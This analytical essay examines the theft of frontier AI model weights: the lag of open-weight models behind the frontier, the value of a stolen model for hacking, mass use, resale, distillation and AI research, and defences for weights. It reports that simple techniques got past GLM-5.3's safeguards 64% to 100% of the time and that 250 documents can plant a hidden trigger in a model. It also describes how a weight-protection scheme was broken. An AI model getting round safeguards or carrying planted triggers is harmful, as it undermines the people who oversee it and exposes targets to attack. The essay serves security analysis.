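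Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models were around three months behind the frontier on average in October 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI measured a lag of four months on its index of general ability, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 had about the same overall ability as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The newest figures are in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka calculated on December 3 that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

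Open-weight models may lag further behind in hacking. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from a range of six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated six to seven months in October. The two organizations used different tests, so the lag did not necessarily grow between July and October.

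These figures give a rough idea of how long a stolen model stays ahead. Let L be the lag, a the model's age at the time of the theft, counted from its release, and d the time the thief needs to get it working, all in months. The advantage over free models then lasts about

L − a − d months.

If free models catch up with a frontier model six months after its release, a thief who steals a month-old model and has it running a month later gets a four-month advantage. If the model is already four months old and its design takes three months to reconstruct, a free model of equal ability will probably come out before the stolen copy works. A thief who steals a model three months before its release and needs one month to get it running stays ahead for eight months.

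The calculation assumes that developers keep publishing strong models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, expects Chinese officials to restrict open releases only if they decide the security risks outweigh the economic and reputational benefits. Companies may also stop for business reasons. Alibaba kept the most powerful version of its Qwen 3.6 series closed, but resumed publishing its top models' weights with Qwen 3.8. If the leading Chinese developers all stopped publishing, a stolen model could stay ahead for much longer.

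### A few copies for hacking or other harm

Every attacker in the table could run a few copies of a stolen model, but free models are already good at hacking. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August, can build complete cyberattacks on its own. Anthropic had announced the first model with this ability, Claude Mythos Preview, four months earlier. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

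Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but independent tests also show that GLM-5.3 is dangerous. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 of computing power. A criminal group that wants help with such attacks has little reason to steal a model.

A stolen frontier model would help more with long attacks on well-defended networks than with short hacking tasks. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, a free model, was four months behind the closed frontier on 70 short hacking tasks. It was almost seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute had fewer long tests and considers them weaker evidence. If the lag stays at six to seven months, a free model will match GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026,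 in about May or June 2027. Until then, someone with a stolen copy could probably break into some networks that they could not break into with a free model.

Webster points out that a threat also depends on the user's skill and resources. When Anthropic announced what Mythos Preview could do, it had a team of security experts and a lot of computing power working with the model. Webster asks whether any attackers have the skill, the computers and the motive, and lack only a better model. Some intelligence agencies are probably in this position. Criminal groups often lack the skill too, but a strong model can increasingly supply it, as both Astra models did when they broke into AISI's hardest test network without human help.

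Banerjee lists mass surveillance and weapons development among the other harmful uses of a stolen model. Some models that were not stolen also have weak safeguards in these areas. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the US models it was compared with. A thief would therefore gain mainly from the stolen model's greater ability.

### Mass use at home and China's motives

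If a government wanted 100 million citizens to use a stolen trillion-weight model, and each needed 10,000 tokens of output a day (about ten long answers), the model would have to produce a trillion tokens a day. That would take roughly 8,600 of the servers described earlier, with 69,000 chips in total. Large operators use their chips more efficiently, but they need extra capacity for busy hours. Only a leading state has that many chips, and Ord's argument about inference costs is strongest in this case.

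In return, citizens would get a model a few months ahead of free models. People who use it to write letters or translate would probably notice little difference. A government that wants to sort and summarize citizens' messages could also do most of that work with a free model.

Lohn told the US-China commission that until recently China had limited reason to steal AI. Lohn thinks US companies are racing to build the most capable systems at any cost, while China is trying to reach as many users as possible with free models that are good enough for many purposes. China's internet firewall blocks US AI services. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that, as of April 2026, China had bought none of the American chips that Washington had recently allowed it to buy.

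Lohn suggests that Chinese leaders may fear that a foreign supplier could cut them off in a crisis, or that a foreign model might promote its makers' views or contain hidden triggers that change its behavior. Nobody could cut off a stolen copy, but the other two risks would remain. Lohn cites research in which 250 documents were enough to plant a trigger in a model. A careful government might therefore use a stolen American model for hacking but keep it out of its ministries.

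Lohn thinks the motives for theft are growing because the best models now give their users an advantage in hacking. When Lohn testified, Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview so tightly that China would have had to steal it to find out what it could do. AI companies also have a backlog of thousands of newly discovered software flaws, which makes them attractive targets. That backlog is not in the weights, but an intruder who came for it might take the weights as well.

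The motive to steal Mythos Preview has weakened since April because Anthropic has released a less capable version to the public, as Webster notes, and GLM-5.3 is free to download. But a similar motive will arise whenever a developer has a much stronger model that outsiders cannot try.

### Selling or giving away a stolen model

Banerjee doubts that thieves could profit from offering a stolen model to the public. A state with few chips, such as Russia, could not match the prices of OpenAI, which has far more infrastructure and customers. The thieves might do better with an unreleased model that outperformed everything on the market at its price, but Banerjee expects the developer would then release its best model and undercut them.

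The developer could also find out whether a public service was using its model. Banerjee suggests training the model to react to a secret phrase, which the developer could then type into the suspected service.

The point about prices is convincing for ordinary customers, but criminals might pay more for a service that nobody monitors. A thief could supply them from a few busy servers at a reasonable cost. But the service would compete with others that run free models, so it could charge extra only while the stolen model was clearly better.

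A thief might instead sell the weights to another government. Banerjee guesses that some governments might pay $100 million or more, but doubts that the weights are worth much when free models are only a few months behind. At GPT-6 Astra's public price, $100 million would buy 2 trillion output tokens, about 15 times as many as the Navier–Stokes project used. A government would probably pay that much only for something it could not get as a customer, such as an unreleased model or complete secrecy. Buyers could also resell their copies, which would push the price down.

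Activists might publish stolen weights for ideological reasons. Banerjee thinks a state is unlikely to do this because revealing the theft would harm it diplomatically. Lohn thinks Chinese technology theft is partly meant to damage US markets, but also explains that China's free models already undercut US companies. China can therefore put pressure on their prices without publishing stolen weights.

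### Training a rival model

Banerjee also expects thieves to learn little about AI research from the weights alone, with one exception. If the developer had trained the model on internal documents, or the model had kept learning while it worked inside the company, a thief might be able to get the company's secrets by asking the model about them. A reader replied that developers probably leave such secrets out of the training data. That is plausible for a public product, but less certain for a model that a company trains for its own researchers.

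Banerjee's list leaves out distillation, which is probably the most useful thing a rival developer could do with the weights. If a company's best model is three months behind the frontier, like Kimi K3.1 Pro in Raschka's comparison, perfect copying would move it forward by three months. A company at Ergo's level would gain almost six months. Companies further behind have more to gain, but many of them also have fewer chips for training.

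### Speeding up AI research

A stolen model could also help a rival design the experiments for its next model. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models do this on eight research problems, in areas such as choosing training data and fine-tuning. The model under test described each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent ran it on a single chip, with a limit of 40 chip-hours per problem. For comparison, 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two attempting each problem, and the best human attempt on each was the standard.

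Their main measure, for a model and an expert who reach the same score, is

compute multiplier = chip-hours the expert needed / chip-hours the model needed.

They also compared the final results, on a scale where a naive solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1.

| | Weights | Compute multiplier | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 2.30 | 1.14 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 1.60 | 1.13 |
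| Best human attempt | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 0.45 | 0.89 |

By these figures, Opus 5.5 needs about a quarter as much chip time as GLM-5.3. The best multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so a fourfold difference is about six months of progress, similar to the lag in hacking. The individual figures are uncertain, and the 95% interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Final results differ much less than chip time. When GLM-5.3 used the full 40 hours, it got most of the way to the experts' results, so a rival with plenty of chips has less to gain from the theft.

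A rival developer would also keep its own researchers in charge of experiments they could design better than GLM-5.3. If they are as good as the best experts in the study, the stolen model would make their experiments 2.3 times as efficient, rather than four times.

Experiments are only part of a research project. If they take up a share f of the time and the model makes them m times as fast, the whole project becomes

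1 / (1 − f + f/m)

times as fast. With f = 0.5 and m = 2.3, this comes to 1.39, so the rival would do about 8.4 months of work in six months. A model with twice the multiplier would raise the figure only to 1.64, because the other half of the work would take as long as before.

The gain in real research may be smaller. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that could be scored quickly and reliably, and they did not test the choice of which problems to work on. When they hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four problems are too few to be sure of the drop. They also classified 540 of the models' submissions by originality and found that none contained a component new to the literature.

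A thief who is short of chips might gain nothing. Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 1.29 at its highest reasoning setting and 0.58 at its lowest, which is almost the same as GLM-5.3 at its highest. A thief who had to limit the stolen model's reasoning could therefore do about as well with GLM-5.3, which is free.

Many rivals can pay for access to Opus 5.5, so stealing a model makes more sense when it is not for sale. Banerjee considers stealing an unreleased model the most valuable kind of theft, and gives the example of a future OpenAI model, GPT-8, that the company uses only internally and that makes its research five times as fast. A country that was behind could steal GPT-8, speed up its own research and perhaps overtake its competitors. Banerjee thinks the unreleased model might not be as valuable to steal if it did not speed up research.

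*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) tells a fictional story of this kind, based on trends, expert advice and about 25 tabletop exercises. In it, a US company called OpenBrain develops Agent-2, which can triple the pace of the company's research on AI methods, and decides not to release it. Chinese intelligence has already considered stealing the weaker Agent-1, but it may get only one chance, because OpenBrain would tighten its security after a theft. In February 2027 Chinese intelligence steals Agent-2, and China's leading AI company, DeepCent, hurries to get the model running efficiently so that it can help with research.

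In the story, DeepCent probably doesn't have to reconstruct the architecture, because Chinese spies have followed OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets for years and have sometimes stolen code. Russian spies steal such secrets too, but Russia has no major AI project that could use them. DeepCent's main problem is a shortage of chips. China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, and at the time of the theft 40% of China's total is in DeepCent's central site. If China's share has not changed, that site has about 5% of the world's AI computing power.

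OpenBrain develops Agent-3 in March, so the stolen model falls behind within weeks. It could still be very valuable, because a model that tripled DeepCent's research speed would add two extra months of progress for every month of use, though with so few chips DeepCent would probably gain less. The scenario is informed guesswork, and Kokotajlo and colleagues have since made some of their forecasts later. Current models are also much weaker research assistants than Agent-2, if the TasteVal results are a fair guide.

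### Defenses based on the missing parts

A developer can store the configuration, tokenizer and code apart from the weights, at least in backups, old checkpoints and files in transit. In a working service, the developer could also convert text into tokens on separate machines, so that an intruder on the servers that hold the weights would not find the tokenizer or the chat template there. There appears to be no published test of how long such measures would delay a thief, and they would slow down engineers who need these files every day.

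Another approach is to encrypt the weights so that only approved chips can use them. This could make a copied file worthless, unless the thief also stole the keys, as the thieves do in *AI 2027*. Cryptographic methods can also let a computer run a model without revealing the weights, but *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) notes that they require orders of magnitude more computation than ordinary inference. The paper also mentions research on models built into circuits that work only in a particular configuration, but this method has no formal proof of security.

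Yang and colleagues tested a cheaper scheme called TaylorMLP, which lets a developer publish an altered version of a model's weights. The altered weights W′ are supposed to produce the same answers as the original weights W, but up to eight times more slowly, and to keep W hidden. Leaving out the keys that some schemes use, the basic security requirement is

Pr[A(W′) ≈ W] ≤ ε.

The basic requirement for a protection scheme is that no efficient attacker should have more than a negligible chance of recovering the original weights. A stricter requirement is that nobody should be able to get the same answers faster than the developer intended, by any method. An attacker who recovers the original weights can run them at full speed, so a scheme that fails the basic requirement also fails the stricter one. Yang and colleagues recovered TaylorMLP's original weights, so TaylorMLP met neither requirement.

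Better schemes may exist, but Huang and colleagues' successful attack on the token-shuffling defense is another reason to ask for a security proof. Even a working eightfold slowdown would do little to stop a thief with a single target. In the earlier example, the cost of eight chips for one cyber-range run would rise from $370 to about $3,000, and the run would take five days. The slowdown would hinder mass use far more, raising the earlier estimate of 69,000 chips to about 550,000.

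Export controls similarly have the most effect on uses that need many chips. Lohn recommends more money for the US agency that enforces them and expects further bills that would require chips to report their location. Lohn accepts that location checks have drawbacks and that smugglers may evade them, but thinks the chips are valuable enough to justify some sacrifices. Neither measure would stop a thief from renting two servers, and rental companies would find it hard to tell a stolen model from a large open-weight one.

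Keeping the architecture secret is likely to delay a thief rather than stop one, because the thief can test guesses about it against the weight file. Other developers may also publish the same idea, or an engineer who knows it may change jobs. The company cannot then change the design of the stolen copy the way it could replace a stolen password.

The delay is still valuable because the stolen model's lead over free models is short. A small group without specialists might be working out the architecture when an equally good model becomes free to download.
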